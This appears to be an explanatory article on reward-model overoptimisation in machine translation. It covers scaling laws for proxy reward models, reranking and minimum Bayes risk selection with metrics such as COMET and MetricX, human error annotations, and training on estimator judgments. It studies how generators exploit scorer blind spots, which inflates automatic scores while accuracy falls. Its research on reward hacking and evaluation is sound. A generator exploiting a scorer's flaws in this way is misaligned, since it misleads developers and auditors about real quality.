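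If the errors are independent of quality and light-tailed enough, average quality keeps rising with the threshold for as long as better outputs exist. Independence requires more than errors that average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a scorer whose errors meet that condition and are normally distributed, but occur only on outputs within one standard deviation of average quality. The highest scores then come almost entirely from these near-average outputs, when their errors are large and positive, so average quality stops rising. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, although by the standard approximation for normal tails it should be 1.

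Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B, gave to 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found none large enough to matter. This suggests that heavy tails were not a serious problem for those reward models, but the search covered a tiny part of all possible texts. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and quality is a more likely explanation for the falls in quality that Gao and colleagues measured. A blind spot is an extreme form of such dependence.

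### The 10,000 translations after training

A blind spot does more damage to flagging than to average quality. In the earlier example, the estimator flagged 240 of the 300 bad translations among 10,000. Suppose 250 of the 300 were of a kind it catches 96% of the time, such as missing clauses, and the other 50 lay in a blind spot, such as fluent literal translations of slang. The developer then trains the generator to raise the estimator's score. Training removes most of the errors that lower the score, but it doesn't discourage errors in the blind spot, and some changes that raise the score produce more of them.

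| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Bad translations of the kind the estimator catches | 250 | 25 |
| Bad translations in the blind spot | 50 | 200 |
| All bad translations | 300 | 225 |
| Bad translations flagged | 240 | 24 |
| Recall | 80% | 11% |
| Bad translations released unread | 60 | 201 |

The generator now makes a quarter fewer bad translations, but the estimator catches 90% fewer, which makes the improvement look far larger than it is. Yet more than three times as many bad translations reach users, because the reviewer no longer sees most of them.

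Correcting for false alarms makes the audit result look even better. If the false-alarm rate is still 10%, the estimator flags about 1,002 translations. A developer who still assumes a recall of 80% would calculate that about 2 translations in 10,000 are bad, when the true number is 225. If training has also lowered the false-alarm rate, which is likely because training raises scores generally, the same calculation gives a negative number, which would at least show that something had changed.

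Recall would have fallen even if training had created no new errors. With 25 bad translations of the first kind and the original 50 in the blind spot, the estimator would catch 24 of 75, or 32%. Training would still have been a success, because only 51 bad translations would reach users instead of 60. A drop in recall therefore doesn't prove that the generator has learned to exploit the estimator, but it does mean that the old recall figure no longer applies to the new generator. Only human scores of the new outputs can provide a new figure.

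### The first systematic measurement

These numbers are invented. Measuring the real effect requires knowing the true quality of outputs at many stages of optimisation, and paying people to score enough of them at each stage would be very expensive. To avoid this expense, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a model in place of the human scorers.

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard, so its scores counted as true quality by definition. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to ordinary chat instructions by marking the answer it scored higher in each pair. They used 90% of these labels to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a generator against a proxy, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores during optimisation.

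Gao and colleagues used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far optimisation had moved the generator. KL divergence is the average, over the optimised generator's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output has become than it was at the start. It is zero if nothing has changed. They worked with its square root, d = √KL. For best-of-n, KL can be calculated from the number of candidates alone, as log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 1.43 for 20 candidates, 2.43 for 1,000 and 3.16 for 60,000.

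The gold score first rose with distance and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Two curves fitted the gain in gold score well:

best-of-n: gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method, the size of the proxy and its training data. In the simple model with normal errors, m is almost proportional to d, so quality would follow nearly a straight line. The a term corresponds to that line, and the b term covers what the simple model leaves out. Gao and colleagues attribute the b term mostly to outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data.

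For best-of-n, the curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Doubling the distance takes many more candidates. If quality peaked at 20 candidates, the gain would not disappear until about 10,000. For reinforcement learning, the curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. That point is easier to reach by accident, since d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Training for about 2.7 times the optimal number of steps would produce a generator that has a high proxy score but is no better than the original.

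Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using pools of up to 1,000 candidates, before they ran the experiment with up to 60,000. The larger experiment therefore tested the curve on new data, and the curve still held.

Larger proxies did better, and b fell smoothly as they grew. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it was better to begin with, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same, and its quality peaked at nearly the same distance. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who uses a small scorer with a large generator, though only two generator sizes were tested, both small by current standards.

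The distance at which quality peaks depends on the method, so a safety limit set for one method doesn't carry over to another. Reinforcement learning moved the generator much further than best-of-n did for the same gain. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead, the two looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in gold score.

The experiment's main weakness is its gold standard. People who label answers can choose one that only appears to do what they want, and a proxy trained on their labels learns the mistake. No such mistake is possible in the experiment, because the answer the gold model scores higher is better by definition. The gold model and the proxies also had the same architecture, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between reward models may keep their results from transferring to real settings. If the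 gold model and a proxy miss some of the same flaws, human-judged quality would fall more steeply than the gold score. The gold model's labels also lacked the inconsistency of human labels. For these reasons, the shape of the curves is more trustworthy than the position of the peak.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train a generator directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Overoptimisation therefore doesn't require an explicit scorer, since training on preference data can have the same effect.

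Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and asked how the amount of preference data limits the gain. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies between 0.6 and 4 billion, and they used up to 8,192 candidates. They proved, for a simplified setting with normally distributed quality, that no method can gain more than an amount proportional to

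√min(K, log M)

Further optimisation stops helping once the KL divergence K reaches log M, where M is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data. This leaves aside a constant for how many of those comparisons are relevant to a given prompt. For best-of-n, K is roughly log n, so the number of candidates worth generating should grow about in proportion to M.

In the experiments, the best gold score achieved at any pool size grew very slowly as M, the amount of preference data, increased from 600 to 300,000. The square root of log M fitted this growth well, but for the smallest proxies log M itself fitted about equally well. Under either formula, more preference data allows more optimisation, but with rapidly diminishing returns. As in the original study, a model supplied the true quality, so the new results don't show what happens when the labels are misleading.

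### Accuracy and robustness

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs of answers in which it scores the better answer higher. If the simple model held, this would be all they needed. With normal, independent errors, an accuracy of A implies that the following share of any apparent gain is real:

real share = sin²(π · (A − ½))

The scorer in the example, whose errors varied as much as quality did, ranks about 75% of pairs correctly, and half of its apparent gain is real. If it ranked 90% of pairs correctly, about 90% of the gain would be real.

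Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, worked out the same relationship numerically and compared it with experiments. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, each on data in which they had reversed a different share of the labels. Each reward model in turn served as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies. For every pair, they optimised a generator against the proxy and recorded the gain in gold score as a fraction of the gain from optimising directly against the gold model.

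Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Accuracy is therefore a useful predictor, but proxies with similar accuracy gave quite different results. Quality hardly fell at any distance when one reward model was the gold standard, while nearly every proxy led to a visible decline when another was. Since all ten reward models came from the same base and differed mainly in how noisy their data was, reward models from different developers may vary even more.

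A benchmark also has to contain the right comparisons, as Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*. They tested 14 public reward models on mathematics problems, where answers can be marked right or wrong without a gold model. For each reward model, they selected the best of up to 1,024 answers and fitted the best-of-n curve twice, once to the reward model's own scores and once to correctness. They measured the degree of overoptimisation as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the correctness curve.

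Kim and colleagues then checked how well 16 benchmark designs predicted overoptimisation. In the mathematics part of RewardBench, people wrote the correct solutions and an early version of GPT-4 wrote the incorrect ones. Scores on this design explained only 3% of the variation in overoptimisation for one of the two generators tested. The human solutions were much shorter than GPT-4's, so a reward model could do well by giving shorter solutions higher scores. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the human solutions step by step and took the incorrect ones from a variety of models, the figure rose to 82%. It reached 94% with three correct and three incorrect answers per problem, all from various models.

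That is an impressive improvement for a change in test data alone. But Kim and colleagues warn against designing a benchmark to maximise this number. The designs that best predicted overoptimisation under best-of-n were not the best at predicting the results of reinforcement learning. With only 14 reward models, some of the differences between designs may also be due to chance.

A scorer is robust if it stays accurate on outputs that someone found by searching for high scores, not only on the outputs in a test. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested reward models on altered versions of their inputs and trained some to be more robust. Generators that used the robust reward models produced the better output in at most 59% of comparisons with generators that used a conventionally trained one, which is a real but modest gain.

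Even a scorer that makes few errors might be a poor one to train on. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow if a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything a generator currently produces, however accurately it ranks those outputs. The same reward model can give widely varying scores to one generator's outputs and nearly identical scores to another's, so the best choice depends on the generator. This makes it harder to rank scorers on a fixed test set.

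### Why fresh test inputs do not help

Overoptimisation resembles overfitting, a more familiar problem in machine learning. An overfitted model has learned details of its training examples that don't apply to others, so it does well on those examples and badly on new ones. This is why developers test models on data they kept out of training.

An overoptimised generator can score just as well on new inputs, because it has learned a general way to produce outputs that the scorer rates highly. If it has learned to apologise, it will also apologise when answering new questions, and the reward model will give those answers high scores too. Lambert says the trouble is that the metric was never quite right. In the example with 20 candidates, a fresh set of sentences would again show an apparent gain of 2.64 and a real gain of 1.32.

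Overfitting and overoptimisation therefore need different checks. An evaluator can detect overfitting by testing the generator on new inputs with the same scorer. Detecting overoptimisation requires a different way of judging the outputs, preferably by people, though the inputs and even the outputs can stay the same.

Gao and colleagues point out that overfitting is a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the flawed measure is performance on a finite set of examples. Reward models can also overfit. A reward model that has learned accidental features of its preference data will make errors that a generator can exploit on any input.

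Splitting the preference data deals with some of these errors. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic divided a preference dataset in two and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised a generator against one reward model and tracked its scores on both. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model no longer carried over to the second. The second model had not learned the quirks of the first model's data, so its scores could show that the generator was exploiting them. But both halves reflected the same raters' tastes. If the raters were too fond of confident answers, both models would reward confidence, and both scores would keep rising after true quality had begun to fall.

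## Choosing among candidate outputs with the estimator

Selection among finished outputs is the easiest form of interference to study, because a researcher can switch it off and have people score the translations with and without it. The usual baseline is greedy decoding, where the generator picks the most probable next token at every step and so produces a single translation.

### How the two procedures work

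Reranking and minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding both start from a pool of candidates. The developer gets different candidates from one generator by sampling, which means drawing each token at random according to the generator's probabilities.

Reranking scores each of the n candidates with the estimator and delivers the best. MBR decoding uses a reference-based metric, u, to compare each candidate hᵢ with every other candidate hⱼ as a stand-in reference. With x as the source, it picks the candidate that maximises

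average over j of u(x, hᵢ, hⱼ)

When the candidates serve as references for one another, the winner is the one that most resembles the rest of the pool. Suppose that 14 of 20 samples translate "chard" correctly as "Mangold" and six have "Schmalz" (lard). A candidate with "Mangold" matches most of its references on that word and will probably win. If 14 samples had "Schmalz", a candidate with that error would probably win instead. Reranking ignores how common a wording is, so a single bad sample can win if the estimator overrates it.

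Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, work out what reranking costs. Processing one token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter. Let the generator have G parameters and the estimator E. If the prompt has P tokens, each translation T, and the source and translation together S, then

operations ≈ 2G(P + nT) + 2E · nS

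The generator processes the prompt once for all candidates. With a 7-billion-parameter generator, a half-billion-parameter estimator, 20 candidates, a 100-token prompt, 50-token translations and S equal to 100, reranking takes about eight times as many operations as producing one translation. The estimator accounts for only 11% of the total.

MBR decoding can take much more computation, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the pool size. It takes 380 comparisons for 20 candidates and 16,256 for 128. COMET reduces the work by encoding each text separately as a vector and combining the vectors only at the end. The encoding, which takes most of the computation, therefore runs only once per text, and comparing each pair takes little more. A metric that encodes the translation and the reference together has to process every pair in full.

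### Wrong numbers and misspelt names

Selection can also help researchers find a scorer's blind spots. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) trained translation models from German to English and English to German, took 100 samples per sentence and used COMET to choose among them. In one German sentence, a musician called Green had left his band in 1970, but the selected translation gave the year as 1980. Another selected translation misspelled the name of Algeria's President Tebboune as "Tebboene". Such errors occurred even when most of the 100 samples had the correct number or name.

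To count such errors, Amrhein and Sennrich compared the numbers in each source with those in the chosen translation and checked the mismatches by hand. When the translation was chosen with BLEU or chrF++ (a variant of chrF that also counts words), about 4.5% of numbers were wrong. The share was 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with a 2021 version trained to predict MQM scores, so training on expert annotations didn't solve the problem here. Beam search, an ordinary decoding method that looks for a highly probable translation, matched the source's numbers better than any of these selection methods. Random sampling had put more wrong numbers into the pool, and selection with COMET too often failed to exclude them.

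Amrhein and Sennrich then measured how much each kind of error lowers the MBR score by changing one thing at a time in a correct translation. Altering a number lowered the score by 0.037 on average, altering a person's name by 0.068 and altering a random noun by 0.232. When they used two human translations as references instead of the 100 samples, all three drops were larger, but altering a noun still lowered the score about five times as much as altering a number.

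An earlier test at WMT did not reveal this problem. COMET was given a correct human translation and a copy with the numbers swapped, and it mostly scored the correct one higher. But real candidates differ in many ways at once. A scorer that passes a test of each error in isolation can still choose a candidate with the wrong year if smoother wording raises the score more than the error lowers it.

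Retraining COMET on examples of these errors helped only in part. Amrhein and Sennrich took about 61,000 translations with altered numbers and names, lowered their scores, and added them to the original 640,000 training examples. When they lowered the scores the most, the retrained COMET chose translations with fewer wrong numbers and names. The better of BLEU and chrF++ still did better than the retrained COMET on numbers and names in both translation directions. These versions of COMET are old, and the exact figures may not hold for newer ones.

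### The metric that selects improves most

*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) reports the broadest comparison of selection metrics. Kovacs and colleagues generated 128 samples for each source text with Gemini 1.0 Pro, a general language model from Google. They then selected translations with each metric in turn, using MBR decoding for the reference-based metrics and reranking for the quality estimators. They scored every resulting set of translations with every metric, giving a grid of selectors against evaluators.

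Each metric's score improved greatly when that metric was used to select the translations. Selecting with MetricX cut the MetricX score by more than half, from 1.58 to 0.656 (lower is better), but sentence-level BLEU fell sharply, from 26.4 to 18.1 (higher is better).

Pombal and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Tower-v2-7B, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, and pools of 20 candidates. Their English–Chinese results show how the rest of the metrics react:

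| MBR decoding with | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | COMETKiwi | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 |
| BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 81.08 | 1.43 |
| COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |

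Selecting outputs with COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points. Pombal and colleagues cite a conversion by which a gain of that size would normally mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time, but they add that interference probably makes this an overestimate. Selecting with COMET or BLEURT also improved COMETKiwi and MetricX scores, but it lowered chrF and BLEU by three points or more. Selecting with chrF or BLEU changed very little. Results were similar with a larger generator of 70 billion parameters and pools of 50 candidates.

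For English–German, German–English and Chinese–English, COMET and BLEURT scores each rose when the other metric was used to select outputs. In the direction shown in this table, each fell slightly, which makes the two metrics seem like good checks on each other here.

The scores of single segments are more worrying. Pombal and colleagues first looked at an improvement made without using a metric, by moving from the 7-billion to the 70-billion-parameter generator with greedy decoding. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of segments. When the improvement came from COMET selection instead, that share was about 63%. COMET rose while chrF fell in about a third of segments, and segments whose chrF score stayed the same gained almost 2 COMET points on average.

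Selection by BLEURT shifted COMET's scores in the same way, though less strongly. COMET's average fell by only 0.16, while chrF fell by more than 4 points. Without interference, a chrF loss that large would usually come with a larger drop in COMET. An evaluator who looked only at the averages would have concluded that the selection had not affected COMET.

Some of this gap may arise because chrF deducts points for any wording that differs from the reference, including good wording. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge this and repeated the analysis with human scores in place of chrF. They compared two strong systems from the 2024 WMT contest with four weaker ones. The strong systems were GPT-4, which represented a system without interference, and Tower-v2-70B with COMET selection, which represented one with it. For the same difference in human scores, Tower had a larger advantage in COMET than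 GPT-4 did. This supports their account, but GPT-4 and Tower differ in more than selection. Tower's developers had also filtered its training data with metrics, which may have contributed to the result.

### Model judges as selectors

Language models that grade translations show the same pattern. Pombal and colleagues tested two for Chinese–English, both of which they also used for MBR decoding. Prometheus 2 is an open model with 7 billion parameters, trained to grade other models' outputs in general. InstructScore is a judge for text such as translations. Higher is better on all four measures:

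| MBR decoding with | chrF | COMET | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 49.80 | 81.58 | 3.54 | −6.07 |
| COMET | 48.87 | 82.32 | 3.58 | −5.83 |
| Prometheus 2 | 46.99 | 80.78 | 4.06 | −5.99 |
| InstructScore | 47.24 | 81.00 | 3.66 | −4.86 |

When either judge selected the translations, its own score rose sharply, the other judge's score rose a little, and COMET and chrF both fell. A developer who selected with Prometheus 2 would have found a small improvement when checking with InstructScore and a decline when checking with COMET. Only human scores for these translations could show which check was right. The result does show that a judge that produces its grades as text is no safer than a regression model when used as both selector and auditor.

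### What human annotators found

Kovacs and colleagues paid for the human scores that would settle such a disagreement. They covered six language pairs, from English into German, Hausa, Swahili, Hindi and Malayalam and from Chinese into English, with 400 source segments each. Annotators marked errors under MQM in up to 15 translations of each segment, and the same person annotated every translation of a given segment, so a strict annotator couldn't put one method at a disadvantage. Scores ran from 0 to 25, and lower is better. These are the averages for the methods tested in all six pairs:

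| Method | All errors | Accuracy | Fluency | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.52 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| MBR with MetricX | 1.59 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Reranking with MetricX-QE | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| MetricX-QE, then MBR with MetricX | 1.53 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Average rank over many metrics | 1.27 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Human reference | 1.80 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

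Selections made with MetricX were about as good as greedy decoding, and those made with MetricX-QE, its reference-free version, were significantly worse. So annotators detected no improvement from the selection that more than halved the MetricX score.

Some language pairs did worse than the average. For Chinese–English, MetricX selection raised the error score from 2.56 to 3.15. For English–Malayalam, MetricX-QE raised it from 1.74 to 2.60, and for English–German, reranking with the largest COMETKiwi raised it from 2.22 to 2.96. One exception was English–Hindi, where MetricX selection cut the score from 0.95 to 0.70, although with 400 segments a difference of that size could be due to chance.

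XCOMET and three versions of COMETKiwi all scored the translations chosen by MetricX-QE higher than the greedy ones, but human annotators found the chosen translations worse. A developer who selected with Google's estimator and audited with one from Unbabel would therefore have wrongly reported an improvement, even though the two came from different laboratories and used different base models. This contradicts an assumption in some earlier work that any metric other than the one used for selection can serve as an auditor.

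### Fluent but wrong

The losses from MetricX selection were in accuracy. Selection lowered errors in the "other" category, which includes style, terminology and local conventions, from 0.43 to 0.30, but it raised accuracy errors by more, from 0.80 to 0.98. For Chinese–English, fluency errors fell from 0.42 to 0.28, while accuracy errors rose from 1.72 to 2.57.

One Chinese–English segment comes from a customer's account of a purchase. The customer has phoned to ask whether an order has shipped, and the next sentence means "The seller says not yet, and can only ship in the afternoon." The greedy translation was slightly clumsy but correct: "The seller said not yet, and it will be shipped in the afternoon." MBR decoding with either MetricX or XCOMET picked a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock yet. This translation reads more naturally on its own, but the annotator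 gave it 10 points for accuracy errors, equal to two major errors.

MetricX and XCOMET also scored the mistranslation higher than the greedy version when given a human reference. MetricX-QE, COMETKiwi and COMET all scored it lower, so their scores could have revealed the error in this sentence.

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR decoding with MetricX loses accuracy because MetricX compares a candidate only with the stand-in references and never with the source. If many samples contain the same fluent invention, the selected candidate will contain it too. This can't be the whole explanation, because MetricX-QE receives the source and its selections had even more accuracy errors. A quality estimator that overrates fluent text can cause the same loss without any stand-in references.

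Another possible explanation for the poor results was the type of text. The German and Chinese test sets included speech transcripts and posts from the social network Mastodon, which are rare in the metrics' training data. But the results showed no clear pattern when split by type of text. For Chinese–English, selecting with MetricX made translations of both news and product manuals worse.

There was also little sign that Kovacs and colleagues had picked the wrong metrics. They computed how well various metrics ranked the annotated translations, including metrics they hadn't used to select translations for annotation. On a rank correlation where 1 is perfect agreement, no single metric got above about 0.34 for Chinese–English or 0.14 for English–German. XCOMET-XL did best for Chinese–English, where MetricX got 0.25. Most of the annotated translations had already been selected using metrics,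 so there were fewer gross errors to detect. The correlations are therefore a fair guide to auditing selected outputs, but they probably understate how well the same metrics would rank an unfiltered pool of candidates.

### Several metrics at once

The best results came from ensembles, which combine several metrics into one selector. The simplest kind ranks the 128 candidates by each metric and picks the one with the best average rank. A version that left out XCOMET and COMETKiwi, whose licences restrict commercial use, reduced the average error score from 1.52 to 1.27. It improved on greedy decoding in all six language pairs, though the gain was not always statistically significant. Accuracy errors fell from 0.80 to 0.70, while fluency errors stayed about the same.

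Kovacs and colleagues think that each metric overrates different bad translations, so one metric's mistake isn't enough to make a candidate win in an ensemble. In the seller example, the rankings from COMETKiwi and COMET outweighed those from MetricX and XCOMET, and the ensembles that averaged ranks chose translations without accuracy errors.

The metrics in an ensemble have to be different enough to correct each other's mistakes. Another method in the study used MetricX-QE to cut the 128 candidates to 32, then chose among them using MBR decoding with MetricX. It scored 1.53, practically the same as greedy decoding, because the two metrics are closely related and share too many of their mistakes. Using a larger and more varied set of metrics in the same two-step design improved the score to 1.27.

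Ensembles also scored well on metrics they didn't include. Measured by XCOMET or COMETKiwi, ensembles without members of those families beat selection by any single metric from outside them. Human annotators confirmed the improvement this time. But MetricX-QE's selections had also scored well on XCOMET and COMETKiwi, even though annotators found them worse than greedy decoding, so high scores on these two metrics alone don't show that a gain is real.

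Selecting with an ensemble of metrics makes the audit harder, because each metric used for selection can no longer serve as a held-out scorer. A developer who puts all the best metrics into the selector may well get better translations but have no good automatic way to measure the improvement. Kovacs and colleagues leave automatic evaluation of selected translations as an open problem and recommend human evaluation where feasible.

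### Why other studies found that people prefer selected translations

The finding that single-metric selection doesn't help contradicts several earlier studies, in which human evaluators preferred the outputs it chose. For example, in work from 2022 that Amrhein and Sennrich cite, people preferred translations chosen by MBR decoding with BLEURT to those from beam search.

Kovacs and colleagues attribute the difference to better generators. Older systems often wrote awkward sentences, so a metric that rewards fluency could remove many real errors. Gemini's greedy translations had few fluency errors to remove, which left only the harm from mistranslations that the metric overrated. The scores for human references fit this account. Earlier studies had rated the references above machine translations, but in this study they scored worse on average than greedy decoding (1.80 against 1.52, where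 lower is better). The exception was Chinese–English, where the reference was slightly better.

This is plausible, though the study used only one generator and so can't show the benefit shrinking as generators improve. The reranking experiments of Tan and colleagues come closer, because they used five sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model, from 3 to 72 billion parameters. COMETKiwi selected from pools of up to 1,024 candidates, and other metrics and human annotators did the evaluating. Four bilingual annotators scored English–Japanese translations from 0 to 100 under Error Span Annotation, with 50 segments for each size of generator:

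| Generator parameters | One random sample | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

These are substantial gains in human ratings. They shrink as the generator improves, as Kovacs and colleagues would predict. With selection, the largest generator scored slightly above the human reference (73.5). However, fifty segments is a small sample, and the 7-billion-parameter generator's single samples scored below those of the 3-billion-parameter one, which suggests a fair amount of noise.

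The choice of baseline matters more than the noise. Tan and colleagues compared the selected translation with one random sample, whereas Kovacs and colleagues compared it with greedy decoding. Random samples tend to be worse than greedy translations, because the generator sometimes draws an improbable token and has to continue from it. Selection has to make up for that loss before it can improve on greedy decoding. In the simple model of selection, picking the best of 20 raised true quality by 1.32 points over the average candidate. If the greedy translation were already 1.5 points better than the average candidate, users would be better off with greedy decoding, even though selection had worked as intended.

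Both studies may well be right, because COMETKiwi can find a good translation in a large, uneven pool that is still no better than what a strong generator produces without sampling. Comparing selected, random and greedy translations from the same Qwen2.5 models would have shown how much of the gain a user would actually see, but Tan and colleagues report no greedy results.

Their automatic results also look more impressive than they should. For English–Chinese, the 7-billion-parameter generator scored 79.1 on XCOMET with 1,024 candidates, compared with 73.6 for a single sample. That was higher than GPT-4 (76.7) and Claude 3.5 (77.8), two of the strongest systems in the 2024 contest. But its BLEU score was 35.4, well below GPT-4's 41.1 and Claude 3.5's 42.1. Tan and colleagues avoided evaluating with COMETKiwi itself, but XCOMET belongs to the same family. Without human scores for that comparison,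 it would be unsafe to claim that the small generator had overtaken GPT-4 and Claude.

The same doubt applies to Tan and colleagues' advice on hardware. By several neural metrics, the 14-billion-parameter generator with about eight candidates matched a single sample from the 72-billion-parameter one, with slightly less computation and 28 gigabytes of memory instead of 114. The memory saving is certain and would appeal to a developer who is short of memory, but selection may have inflated the metrics that showed equal quality. In most other cases, they found that a larger generator gave better quality for the same computation than a small one with a huge pool of candidates.

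### Chinese in place of Icelandic

English–Icelandic was the clearest failure. Qwen2.5 is weak in Icelandic, and as the candidate pool grew, chrF++ fell sharply for every generator except the largest, while all the neural metrics, including the reference-based ones, kept rising.

Tan and colleagues show which translation of one sentence, about the oversight of prisons, COMETKiwi scored highest at each pool size. With up to 64 candidates, the top translations were garbled Icelandic, and their scores rose from 0.30 to 0.36 as the pool grew. With 256 candidates, the top translation switched to Chinese halfway through and scored 0.41. With 1,024, it was almost entirely Chinese and scored 0.80.

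Switching into Chinese is presumably a rare flaw that gets selected only when the pool of candidates is large. COMETKiwi takes only the source and the translation as input, not the language the user asked for. The Chinese text conveys much of the English meaning, so 0.80 may even be a reasonable score for it as a translation into Chinese. A simple language check before scoring would have removed it, but a developer would have to know to look for this flaw.

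## Training the generator on the estimator's judgments

Picking the best of several candidates takes extra computation for every translation and leaves the generator unchanged. A developer can avoid this extra computation by training the generator on the estimator's judgments, so that its first attempt already scores highly. This training also builds the estimator's mistakes into the generator's weights, and how much harm they do depends largely on how strongly the training optimises for a higher score.

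### Filtering the training data

Filtering is the mildest method, because the estimator scores existing sentence pairs, not the generator's output. Pombal and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small open language model from Google, on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. They chose the pairs either at random or by the highest scores from one of three metrics used without references, COMETKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX.

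The three estimators selected very different data. The overlaps that Pombal and colleagues report imply that COMETKiwi's selection shared about 4,800 pairs with MetricX's and 4,600 with xCOMET's. The xCOMET and MetricX selections shared only about 30 pairs, although two random selections of that size would share about 640. Yet these two estimators' scores for translations of the same sentence correlate (0.47). In the top 0.8% of a huge pool, each estimator's quirks probably matter more than the quality they both measure.

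For English–Chinese, each estimator gave its best score to the generator trained on that estimator's selection. In the other three language pairs, however, nearly every metric gave its best score to the generator trained on COMETKiwi's selection. For German–English, MetricX even scored the generator trained on MetricX's selection worse than the one trained on random pairs (7.34 against 5.94, where lower is better).

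BLEU is a useful outside check here, since it is a fixed formula that has no training data in common with the estimators:

| BLEU after training on | Random pairs | COMETKiwi's selection | xCOMET's selection | MetricX's selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | 21.70 | 26.16 | 24.16 | 23.07 |
| English–German | 21.03 | 24.17 | 16.17 | 19.32 |
| German–English | 28.86 | 32.78 | 28.26 | 31.36 |
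| Chinese–English | 13.09 | 14.69 | 13.27 | 14.58 |

Selection with COMETKiwi raised BLEU and chrF in all four language pairs. The improvement is therefore probably real, although no human scores confirm it.

When xCOMET was used to filter the English–German data, BLEU fell by almost five points and chrF by eleven, but xCOMET's reference-free score rose from 61.23 to 63.00. A developer who also used xCOMET to audit the generator would have reported an improvement that five of the seven other measures contradicted.

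### Preference pairs ranked by a metric

For preference training, the developer pairs the translation of a source sentence x that the estimator scores highest, y⁺, with the one it scores lowest, y⁻. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), a common method in translation, then minimises

L = −log σ(β · log [π(y⁺|x) / π(y⁻|x)]) − log π(y⁺|x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the generator gives to translation y, β is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term shrinks as the preferred translation becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The second term keeps the preferred translation probable. Without it, the generator could shrink the first term by making both translations improbable and the rejected one even less probable.

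Once the developer has chosen the pair, the loss does not depend on the gap between the two scores. A translation that the estimator greatly overrates therefore counts no more than one it overrates just enough to be preferred. This limits the damage from extreme scores, but bad translations can still be preferred when the estimator consistently misses their errors.

*Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef et al., 2024) compared CPO with ordinary fine-tuning on high-quality translations. CPO consistently did better on the metric used to rank the preference pairs. Results on other metrics were less consistent, and they differed most between neural metrics and those that count overlapping words or characters. When all the candidates came from the generator being trained instead of several outside systems, the results were more consistent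 across metrics and about as good. One possible reason for the inconsistency with outside systems is that their translations differ in style, so the generator may learn which system's style the estimator overrates.

### How reinforcement learning compounds selection

Reinforcement learning works in rounds. Each round updates the generator towards high-scoring translations, and the updated generator then translates the next batch of sentences. The process needs only text in the source language, which makes it attractive for languages with few existing translations.

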